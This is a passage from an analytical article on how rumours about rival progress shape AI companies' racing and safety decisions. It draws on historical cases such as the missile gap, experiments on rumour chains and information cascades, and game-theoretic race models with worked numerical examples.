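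In November 1944, an Allied mission found good evidence that Germany had no bomb, in papers that a German physicist had left behind in Strasbourg. Once this was clear, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project on grounds of conscience, but almost nobody followed. The project had begun out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued because by then it had other purposes and a great deal of momentum.

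The leading German physicists made the opposite mistake of assuming that they were ahead. In August 1945 the British were secretly recording ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, when news of Hiroshima arrived. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the Americans had an atomic bomb.

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union had, or soon would have, many more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Declassified American estimates show how the numbers changed:

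| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | capable of having 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later evidence | about 4 in 1961 |

The 1958 estimate was about what Soviet industry could produce, not what it had decided to produce, a distinction that was easy to lose in public debate. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the confusion by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In June 1961 the US air force thought the Soviets had at least 120 launchers, while army and navy intelligence thought they had only a few. The army and navy had less reason to want a large American missile force, since the air force would control most of it.

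Satellite photographs settled the matter that September. John F. Kennedy had used the missile gap in his successful 1960 presidential campaign, and it was one of the reasons the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. AI companies can buy access to a rival's released models and test them, an advantage the American agencies lacked before the satellites. But they are about as badly placed as the agencies were to judge models a rival has not released.

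### Which parts of a rumour survive

In most of these cases, people who heard the rumours were right about roughly what the rival was working on. Alpöge and Buckmaster had indeed made a breakthrough on fluid equations, OpenAI had a new method for mathematical reasoning, and Germany and the Soviet Union had nuclear and missile programmes. But people misjudged how much the rival had finished and how soon it would finish the rest.

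One likely reason is that a research topic is easier to repeat than the limits of the research. "They solved Navier–Stokes" is shorter and more exciting than "they solved a related problem, with an outside force and no viscosity", and many people who repeated it would not have understood the difference. Experiments on how messages change as people pass them on can test this explanation more directly. Another reason is that the hearer has to guess what a rival will do next. Compton used what the Germans might know to estimate when they might have a bomb, and the 1958 missile estimate was extrapolated from factories. Both errors lay in what people inferred from partly correct information.

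OpenAI's view of its rivals in 2024 does not fit the pattern. If Greenblatt's source is right, its staff thought the other companies had comparable methods when they had none. They may have relied less on a specific rumour than on a general feeling that good ideas spread quickly.

People who hear rumours about a rival also sometimes underestimate how close it is. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. DeepSeek's V3 similarly surprised American companies. People who argue against racing often cite the missile gap and the German bomb, but someone arguing for it could cite the Soviet bomb.

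Selective memory may also create part of the pattern. Baseless rumours usually fade within weeks and entirely true ones soon look like ordinary news, but partly true ones make better stories. Suppose people hear 100 rumours, of which 60 are baseless, 20 are partly true and 20 are entirely true, and later remember 3 of the baseless ones, 12 of the partly true ones and 5 of the entirely true ones. Partly true rumours would then make up 60% of those they remember but only 20% of those they heard. A company that relied on famous cases would overestimate the chance that the next rumour was at least partly true.

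The Navier–Stokes case became public in such detail because OpenAI succeeded and because Buckmaster objected. If the agents had failed, OpenAI would have had little reason to tell anyone that it had spent millions of dollars on a rumour. Other companies may have done the same without finding anything.

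## Experiments on rumours and on racing

In an experiment, researchers know what the original message was, so they can measure how people change it as they pass it on. They can also show players in a game where a rival stands and record what the players do next. Both are hard to observe at AI companies, where nobody may remember how a rumour started, and a company that speeds up after hearing about a rival might have done so anyway. Researchers have mostly studied rumours and racing separately, using volunteers who had nothing to do with AI companies.

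### Passing a message along a chain

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, set up 15 chains of 7 to 12 people and analysed up to the first ten people in each. The first person in a chain read six media articles with differing views on triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. That person then discussed triclosan with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and found 61 separate pieces of information in them.

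Details disappeared quickly. In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, but only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven more, two of which survived, so two of the five pieces in the last conversation had not been in the first.

The chains also drifted apart, although all 15 had started from the same six articles. On average, 53% of what the first person in one chain said was missing from what the first person in another said. By the tenth person the figure was 87%, and different chains had come to focus on breastfeeding, environmental damage or protests by Greenpeace. A company that hears two very different versions of a rumour therefore can't assume they have separate origins.

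The tone of the messages lasted better than the facts, particularly when it was negative. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the data, about 24% of the negative statements remained by the tenth position, but only 11% of the positive ones. This may be due more to the volunteers' existing views than to bad news in general, because they were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics. Those who thought triclosan was more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In computer simulations based on the experiment, groups that started out unconcerned made messages more reassuring. If AI researchers behave similarly, staff who fear a rival will exaggerate news of its progress, while staff who consider it irrelevant will play the news down.

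Listeners seemed to adopt the tone of what they heard. When a message was 20 percentage points more negative than a listener's initial view, the listener's estimate of the danger typically rose by 9 points more than if the message had matched that view. However, part of this relationship comes from the calculation itself. The researchers subtracted the listener's initial score from both the message's tone and the final score, which can make people appear to move towards a message that they ignored.

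A later experiment avoids this problem by controlling for people's initial views. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, had 154 people pass written messages along 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. People who received more negative messages became more worried and wrote more negative messages themselves. Negative statements made up 74% of statements in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food-additive chains. They became significantly more common along the nuclear chains but not along the food-additive chains, although the two trends did not differ significantly.

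Jagiello and Hills also tested a correction. At the sixth position, they split each chain in two and gave the person on one branch the original, balanced articles as well as the latest message. These readers distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% on the other branch, but in the nuclear chains they were not significantly less negative. There were only seven nuclear chains, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that if an AI company publishes the facts after a rumour, it may correct what people believe happened without making them much calmer. People who already knew more about the topic passed on fewer negative statements, so AI researchers discussing their own field may exaggerate less than these volunteers did.

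Reassurance sometimes spreads better than bad news. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, people in a network could send each other "safe" or "danger" signals about a disaster that might strike. Safe signals spread faster, even when a disaster was coming. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* ran a related experiment over several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds. The players may have learned from being caught unprepared. AI companies that DeepSeek surprised may likewise have become more willing to pass on warnings about the next unfamiliar rival.

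### Following other people's conclusions

A group can also reach a wrong conclusion when nobody distorts anything. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid people for correctly guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Taking turns, each person privately saw a draw from the urn and then announced a guess to the others. An information cascade begins when the earlier guesses are so one-sided that it makes sense to copy them, regardless of one's own draw.

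For example, suppose urn A holds two red balls and one blue, urn B holds one red and two blue, and each is equally likely. The first two players draw red, put the ball back and say "A". Each red draw doubles the odds of A, so they are now 4 to 1. If the third player draws blue, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which still favours A. The third player and everyone after should therefore say "A" whatever they draw, so nobody can infer their draws from their guesses.

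Such a cascade can easily be wrong. If the urn is B, the first two players will both draw red one time in nine and both draw blue four times in nine. One in five of the cascades that begin with the first two guesses therefore leads everyone to the wrong urn. A player who hears nine people in a row say "A" should be only 80% sure that the urn is A, the same as after hearing two. Someone who treated the nine guesses as nine separate draws would think the odds were 512 to 1.

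Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds where early guesses made one possible. Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* and also saw substantial cascades when they rewarded people for agreeing with others. Employees may have a similar incentive if their managers penalise them more for being wrong alone than for being wrong with everyone else.

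AI companies could fall into a cascade when they copy each other's research choices. If two rivals invest heavily in a method, a third may reasonably follow them even though its own small experiments failed, and a fourth will then see three companies that seem to agree. This differs from common-source error because each company has its own evidence, but its choices don't reveal it. It helps to ask people what they saw instead of what they concluded. If 30 players in the urn example announced the colours they had drawn, the majority would point to the wrong urn only about 3% of the time, counting a tie as a coin toss.

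### Racing against a visible rival

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people do when they can see a rival's position. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 in their main analysis. Each player played a company racing one other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps and earned more money that round.

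The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on there was a 20% chance after each round that it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who made only unsafe moves, and half that for a player who made them half the time.

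These rules make an occasional unsafe move very tempting. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, a player whose rival always plays safe can turn a tie into a win with a single unsafe move. That gives the player about a 93% chance of keeping the whole prize, instead of a guaranteed half.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by their choice of gamble in a separate task, to affect how often they made unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players in both groups made unsafe moves about 56% of the time.

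The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players made unsafe moves 64% of the time. That difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as nationality and for paired players' influence on each other. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The better-known results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance and which are more likely to turn up patterns that are due to chance. In one of them, among players who had just played safe and were about level in the race, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.9 (a coefficient of 0.64). That would raise an even chance of playing unsafe to about 65%.

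The results depend on which other factors the analysis includes:

| Analysis | Rival's last move was unsafe | Odds multiplied by | Each step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 2.4 | +0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Simple, plus player's first move | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 2.3 | +0.065 (not significant) |
| Effects vary with recent moves | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 1.9 | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Effects vary with recent moves, plus player's first move | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 1.8 | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
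| Preregistered model | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | 1.3 | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, is below 0.05. Every exploratory analysis found a significant link with the rival's last move. In the preregistered model, which the researchers had planned for testing the role of risk preferences, the link was less than half as strong and just short of significant. That model allows for some pairs playing more unsafely than others throughout. Two reckless players can look as though they are responding to each other when each would have played the same way against anyone, and this may explain some of the difference.

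The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the simple analyses, players who were ahead appeared slightly more likely to play unsafe, perhaps because unsafe moves had put them ahead. The other analyses linked being behind to more unsafe play, but only when both players had just played safe, and only one of these results was significant. In that analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about a third higher for each step behind, but players who had just played unsafe were slightly less likely to do so again if they were behind. The paper's title, which says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, therefore overstates the findings. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the figures are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

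The experiment also can't show how learning a rival's position changes behaviour, because every player could see it. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) did vary what players learned. In that experiment, 180 students in Abu Dhabi bid in pairs for a prize of 20 dirhams. They bid in two stages, the higher total won, and both players paid what they had bid. Between the stages, players learned the rival's exact first bid, whether that bid was above a certain amount, or only who was ahead. The type of feedback had no detectable effect on how much people bid in total.

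The size of the gap did matter. When players knew their rival's exact bid, those who were 5 dirhams behind were about 18 percentage points more likely to bid nothing further than those who had bid the same amount and were level. So people who learn that they are behind may give up instead of taking more risks. Players in the AI race could not give up, since every move took them forward, and the bidders had no safety precautions to skip. A real AI company could give up, skip safety precautions or switch to a different product.

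### An experiment that would combine rumours with a race

No published experiment seems to have combined unreliable rumours with a race in which players choose between speed and safety. The players in the AI race experiment saw accurate information, and the people in the message chains weren't competing. A few other experiments come close. In Ederer and Fehr's *Deception and Incentives*, a manager who gained by understating the gap between two competitors told them how far apart they were. The competitors discounted these reports heavily but did not ignore them. In *Competition, Information, and the Erosion of Morals*, players could lie about their scores, and seeing a competitor's reported scores throughout a tournament did not make them cheat more. Neither experiment involved a message passing through several people.

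An experiment could combine rumours and racing by using recorded races. Researchers would describe a recorded player's position and recent moves to the first person in a chain, and the last person would tell a new player, who would then race against the recording. Because the recorded rival could not react, any link between the rumour and the rival's moves could not come from the rival responding to the new player. Researchers would randomly assign new players to hear nothing, the accurate position, a rumour that had passed through one person, or a rumour that had passed through five. Comparing players who heard nothing with those who heard the accurate position would show the effect of learning a rival's position, and comparing accurate reports with rumours would show how distortion changes that effect.

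The researchers would also need to vary whether the rival was really ahead, level or behind, so that they could tell players who were wrongly alarmed from those who correctly believed the rival was ahead. Each player would estimate the probability that the rival was ahead, both before and after hearing the news. If rumours reduce uncertainty, these estimates should move closer to the truth, whereas alarm would make players too confident that the rival was ahead. Each player's next move would show whether they acted on the change in their estimate.

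Other versions could bring the game closer to the AI industry:

- Some players would hear three reports from one chain, and others would hear one report from each of three chains, to test for common-source error.
- The news would arrive early in some races and late in others, to measure the value of advance notice.
- The people passing on the rumour would sometimes earn money if the player believed the rival was ahead, much as an investor can gain from praising a company.
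- Unsafe moves would sometimes cost a bystander money instead of the player, because much of the harm from an unsafe AI model could fall on people outside the company.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe moves from 50% to 60%, such an experiment would need about 385 players in each group, even counting only one move from each. Four groups would need more than 1,500 players, over four times as many as in the main analysis of the AI race. If every player in the last group heard a different rumour, the chains of five would need nearly 2,000 more people.

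## Race models: how knowledge of a rival changes speed and caution

Researchers can use a mathematical model to see how knowing a rival's position changes behaviour, by working out what the same companies would do with and without that knowledge. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han cannot show this. A model's results depend on assumptions about what companies want and can do, so researchers can use it to explain why news of a rival might make a company more careful or more reckless, but not to determine how often real companies react either way.

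These models look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no company could improve on by changing only its own.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that several later ones build on. In it, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level alone determines the probability of disaster.

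A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The greater its enmity towards a rival, the less it values the rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it considers them equally bad.

The maximum capability determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by being reckless. Giving up every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point seldom changes the winner, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, a reckless team can beat any careful one.

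Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. With two teams, they work as follows:

- Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This is less strange than it sounds, since a team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AI is to build. Both teams then choose the same safety level. Suppose one cuts its level by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 divided by the maximum capability, but its AI also becomes slightly more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when the safety level equals the maximum capability divided by twice the enmity, or 1 if that is lower.
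- Each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take more risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. The more capable team still wins, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak.
- Each team knows both capabilities. Now only the gap between them matters, and the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, again up to 1.

The rule for the last condition follows from what the trailing team could do. Suppose the enmity is 1, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and it chooses a safety level of 0.8. The trailing team can win by choosing a level just below 0.5. It would then have nearly a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, while losing is worth nothing to it. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, so that the trailing team could not win even without any precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If the teams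 are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows anything | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is safest in each row, a result Armstrong and colleagues call the "curse of too much information". A team that doesn't know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or only make a victory more dangerous.

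Frontier AI companies already know a good deal about their own capabilities, so the last two columns are more relevant to them. When the enmity is 1, learning the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous if the maximum capability is above 1, and makes no difference below that. When the enmity is 0.5, it makes the race more dangerous if the maximum is above about 1.67, and safer otherwise.

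Knowing a rival's capability changes which situations are dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from both teams being weak, and doubling the maximum capability cuts the chance of this to about a quarter. If they know both capabilities, the danger comes from a close race, and doubling the maximum only halves the chance of one. Knowing the rival's capability therefore does more harm, compared with not knowing it, in races that are fairly safe overall. When capability matters little and enmity is moderate, nearly every team that knows only its own capability takes large risks. Telling teams the gap reduces the danger in these races, because some trailing teams learn that winning would require more risk than they are willing to take.

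Adding teams usually raises the risk. With an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2 and every capability known, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams alone.

Companies might be able to reduce the enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by every company to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. If the winner gives away some of the prize, losing is less bad. If the enmity is 1 and companies promise half their profits to causes they consider 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls to about 0.63. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can then raise its safety level from 30% to 48%. Bova and colleagues find that companies would seldom want to back out of such a promise after learning each other's capabilities.

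### What happens if the information is wrong

When teams in this model know each other's capabilities, their information is accurate and every team has it. Rumours are often inaccurate and known to only some teams. The leader's rule can be used to work out the effect of mistaken information, though Armstrong and colleagues did not study this.

Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead. If the leader knows this, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If a false alarm makes it believe that it is only 0.2 ahead, it cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. The leader wins in either case, so the false alarm doubles the risk without improving its chance of winning.

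Underestimating the rival can also be dangerous. If the leader believes it is a full point ahead, it takes every precaution. A rival that knows both the true gap and the leader's mistake can then win with a safety level just below 0.4, which makes the risk about 60%. So a company that ignores all rumours doesn't necessarily make the race safer, because it may lose to a less careful competitor.

### When luck also decides the winner

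Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states developing a powerful military technology, such as advanced AI.

How much luck matters depends on a parameter called decisiveness. Suppose one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's. At a decisiveness of 1, the higher-scoring state has a 55% chance of winning. At 6 the chance is 77%, and at 20 it is 98%. As decisiveness rises without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

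Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because when decisiveness is low, a state has little reason to give up precautions for a small gain that luck may wipe out. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. The added danger can be small. If luck plays no part, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk in this example at about 49% whether or not the states know each other's capabilities.

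Luck affects caution more when states know each other's capabilities, because the danger then comes from close races. If two states are almost level and a tiny advantage decides the race, each will sacrifice a lot of safety to get it. When luck matters more, the same sacrifice only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so both become much more careful. States that know only their own capability are on average further apart than the closest rivals, so a little luck barely changes who wins, and they adjust their precautions more gradually as luck increases.

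Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and secrecy is better near the end. They illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals did not know each other's capabilities | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | The missile gap: high risk |
| Rivals knew each other's capabilities | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | The treaty against spreading nuclear weapons: low risk |

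Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, partly because its rivals did not know how far it had got.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case to fit each combination. The missile gap fits awkwardly because American officials thought they were far behind, and in the model a state that knows it is far behind competes less. Emery-Xu and colleagues answer that the Americans did not really know, because the Soviet Union boasted without proving anything. That reading is reasonable, and it makes the case especially relevant to rumours, since a boast that nobody can check may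 cause alarm without persuading anyone to give up.

People can also be wrong about how decisive a race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk, and suggest that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. A rumour could therefore make a company less careful without changing its view of who is ahead. For example, even a company sure of its lead might react to a rumour that whoever finishes the next training run will win.

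It is hard to say how decisive the competition between AI companies is. Training a larger version of a familiar model is fairly predictable, which makes the race more decisive. But companies with the second- or third-best model still find plenty of customers, so a small lead rarely wins everything. The basic race model also has a single winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's technology cause a disaster too, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. That version seems closer to the AI industry, where several companies release powerful models every year.

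### When news that a rival has stopped arrives late

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors joined. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce a model of what two such companies would need to know about each other.

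Each company's technology improves steadily until the company permanently stops developing it. Better technology raises a company's own profits and reduces its rival's. As long as the more advanced company keeps developing, a disaster may end both companies' profits forever. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears.

Companies in this model accept a great deal of risk because they consider only their own lost profits, not other people's lives. If continuing raises a company's future profits by 50% a year, it will continue whatever its rival does until the chance of disaster within a year reaches about 39%. Beyond that threshold, each company would rather stop if the other does too. If they can see each other perfectly, both stop by the time the risk reaches that level, because each knows that its rival will notice and follow.

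Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until it learns this, the rival falls further behind and remains exposed to a disaster caused by the company still racing. If the average delay is long enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, in which neither company stops because each expects that the other would keep going for too long afterwards. Equilibria in which both stop still exist, so a long delay does not make endless racing inevitable.

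In one example, measured in units of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth about 1.18, and stopping alone is worth about 0.74 if the rival never finds out. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if the average time for news of a stop to reach the rival is more than 15 times the average time an endless race would last before disaster. If companies were less patient or gained more from better technology, news would have to travel faster to rule out that equilibrium.

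Doubts about the rival matter more. Fudenberg and Koh next let each company suspect that the other will never stop, whatever it hears. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, which corresponds to odds of 0.09. In the same example, the effect of the delay is no longer simple:

| Average delay | What companies willing to stop can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Both can stop at once, each expecting the other to do the same, though endless racing is also an equilibrium |
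| About 0.56 to 2.3 units | Neither ever stops |
| Less than about 0.56 units | One can stop first, and the other follows when it hears |

Faster news at first makes stopping harder because each company becomes more inclined to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. When news is very slow, a company that waits for proof keeps running the risk for a long time, so it does better to stop when it expects its rival to. As news gets faster, waiting prolongs the risk less, so both companies wait for the other to go first and neither stops. When news is faster still, a company can accept the disadvantage of stopping first because a willing rival will soon find out and follow.

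Even with immediate news, Fudenberg and Koh can show only that, at these odds, two companies willing to stop have at most about a 30% chance of racing forever. In this example, the setback from faster news occurs only if each company thinks there is roughly a 7% to 12% chance that the other is willing to stop. With more trust, companies can stop first before waiting becomes too tempting.

For AI companies, the delay would depend largely on informal channels. Many employees would know that their company had halted a large training run, and some would tell friends elsewhere. A cloud provider might notice unused computers. Word could easily get out within weeks, which would be a short delay in the example if an endless race would last for years before disaster.

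News in the model always proves that the rival has stopped, but informal news leaves some doubt even if it arrives quickly. A friend who says "we've paused" may know about only one project, particularly if the company compartmentalises its work. Idle computers might mean that the company has moved its training to another data centre. The company could also start again the next week, whereas companies in the model stop permanently.

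A company that hears nothing about its rival cannot tell whether the rival is still racing or has stopped without the news getting out. If employees became more careful about talking to friends, this uncertainty would last longer, even if both companies wanted to stop.

### A rumour counted twice

Companies can also hear that a rival has moved ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that learns something about a rival and then decides whether to bring forward its next large investment, such as a training run. Accelerating is worth more if the rival has made an advance that the company can still match. But it costs money and makes an accident more likely, especially if the technology has turned out to have a dangerous capability.

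In Ding's numerical example, a company that accelerates gains 10 if its rival has advanced and nothing otherwise. It also loses 3, or 6 if there is a hazard. The chance of a hazard is 20%. The rival has advanced in 70% of cases with a hazard and 10% of cases without one, so the overall chance of an advance is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 22%. Without any news, the company would expect a net loss of 1.40 from accelerating, so it keeps to its schedule.

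Ding's paper is about verified safety warnings. The extension of its example to an unverified rumour is this reference's own calculation, which assumes that the chance of a rumour depends only on the rival's progress. Among rivals that have advanced, the rumour is equally likely with or without a hazard, and the same is true among rivals that have not.

Suppose the company hears a report of an advance with a likelihood ratio of 2. It should reason as follows:

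1. The odds of an advance were 22 to 78, or 0.282. Multiplying by 2 gives 0.564, which is a probability of 0.564 ÷ 1.564, or 36%.
2. A hazard is present in about 64% of cases with an advance (14 out of 22) and 8% of cases without one (6 out of 78). The chance of a hazard is therefore now 0.36 × 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.08, or about 28%.
3. The expected gain from accelerating is 10 × 0.361, or 3.61. Subtracting the cost of 3 and the expected hazard cost of 3 × 0.279, or 0.84, leaves a loss of 0.23.

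The company should still keep to its schedule. Then an investor repeats the report. The company doesn't realise that both accounts come from one person, so it doubles the odds again, to 1.128. It now believes there is a 53% chance of an advance and a 37% chance of a hazard.

| | No report | One report | Same report counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival has advanced | 22% | 36% | 53% |
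| Chance of a hazard | 20% | 28% | 37% |
| Expected gain from accelerating | 2.20 | 3.61 | 5.30 |
| Basic cost | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Expected hazard cost | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Net result | −1.40 | −0.23 | +1.18 |

The company accelerates because it expects to gain 1.18, although the evidence still implies a loss of 0.23. Other people may lose more. Ding assumes that accelerating raises the chance of an industry-wide accident by 4 percentage points if there is a hazard and 1 point if there isn't. Given the evidence the company has, accelerating by mistake raises that chance by about 1.8 points.

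Common-source error, which is counting one report as several, changes the decision only for reports of middling strength. Accelerating is the better choice once the chance of an advance exceeds about 39%, which takes a likelihood ratio of at least 2.25. A company that counts one report twice will accelerate by mistake only if the report's ratio is between 1.5 and 2.25. If it hears the same report from three people and counts it three times, a ratio of 1.31 is enough to cause the mistake.

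The result would change if the report also revealed something about the danger. In Ding's model, a verified warning makes the hazard certain, so the loss from accelerating rises to 6. But the warning is also evidence that the rival has made progress. If the company heard every warning that a rival could give, it would put the chance of an advance at 70% and expect to gain 1 by accelerating, so a warning could encourage it to accelerate and make the danger worse.

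But rivals choose whether to publish their warnings, and those with a lead to protect have more reason to keep quiet. A published warning is therefore weaker evidence of an advance than it first appears. In one version of the example, a warning implies a 60% probability of an advance, at which the company would neither gain nor lose by accelerating.

Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning about Mythos affected OpenAI's release schedule, but cites OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort as evidence that companies respond when they hear about a rival's progress.

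### When news of a lead discourages rivals

The company Ding describes accelerates because it can still catch up, but Ding notes that an insurmountable lead would have the opposite effect. Suppose that accelerating is worth 5 if the rival has not advanced, since the company might then get there first, and nothing if the rival has. With the other numbers unchanged, the company would expect to gain 0.30 by accelerating before any news. After one report with a likelihood ratio of 2, it would expect to lose 0.64 and so would hold back, whereas in the first example the same report nearly led it to accelerate.

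A company that has made a breakthrough might want its rivals to know, because the news could discourage them. Kocourek, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that a firm gains by revealing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival has not already revealed one. The cost of research presumably matters because a rival that can continue cheaply has little reason to give up. A company that benefits from discouraging its rivals also has a reason to exaggerate, so those rivals should be cautious about rumours that seem to come from the supposed leader.

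A leader that learns its rival is far behind can be more careful. Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule, a leader with an enmity of 1 that learns its lead is 0.7 instead of 0.3 can raise its safety level from 30% to 70%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models companies that can pause and start again. In one equilibrium, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of the available safety measures, then waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. The trailing company keeps racing, so the leader's caution may be temporary.

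A large gap can make the company that is behind either more cautious or more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that choose when to use a risky technology. A trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in this line of research, a larger gap raises the risk when states are very hostile. If losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, a state that is far behind may gamble on the technology rather than accept defeat.

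The main assumptions that decide how a company responds are:

| Assumption | News is more likely to calm if | News is more likely to provoke if |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | it is large and hostility is low | it is small |
| Chance of catching up | the lead is unbeatable | an extra effort could close the gap |
| Role of luck | a small advantage settles little | a small advantage settles the race |
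| Cost of continuing | research is expensive | the company can continue cheaply |

Frontier AI companies meet several of the conditions in the last column. Their best models are close in ability, and DeepSeek and Google released reasoning models within about three months of o1, so companies have good reason to think they can catch up. The expense of research could discourage them, but investors have so far been willing to pay for it. On these assumptions, news of a rival's advance is more likely to make a company speed up than slow down.

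Rumours seldom include enough detail to show how far ahead a rival is. A company that hears "They have had a breakthrough" cannot tell whether the lead is six weeks or two years, so it has to estimate the lead from its own assumptions. If it is used to catching up within months, it will probably assume that it can do so again.
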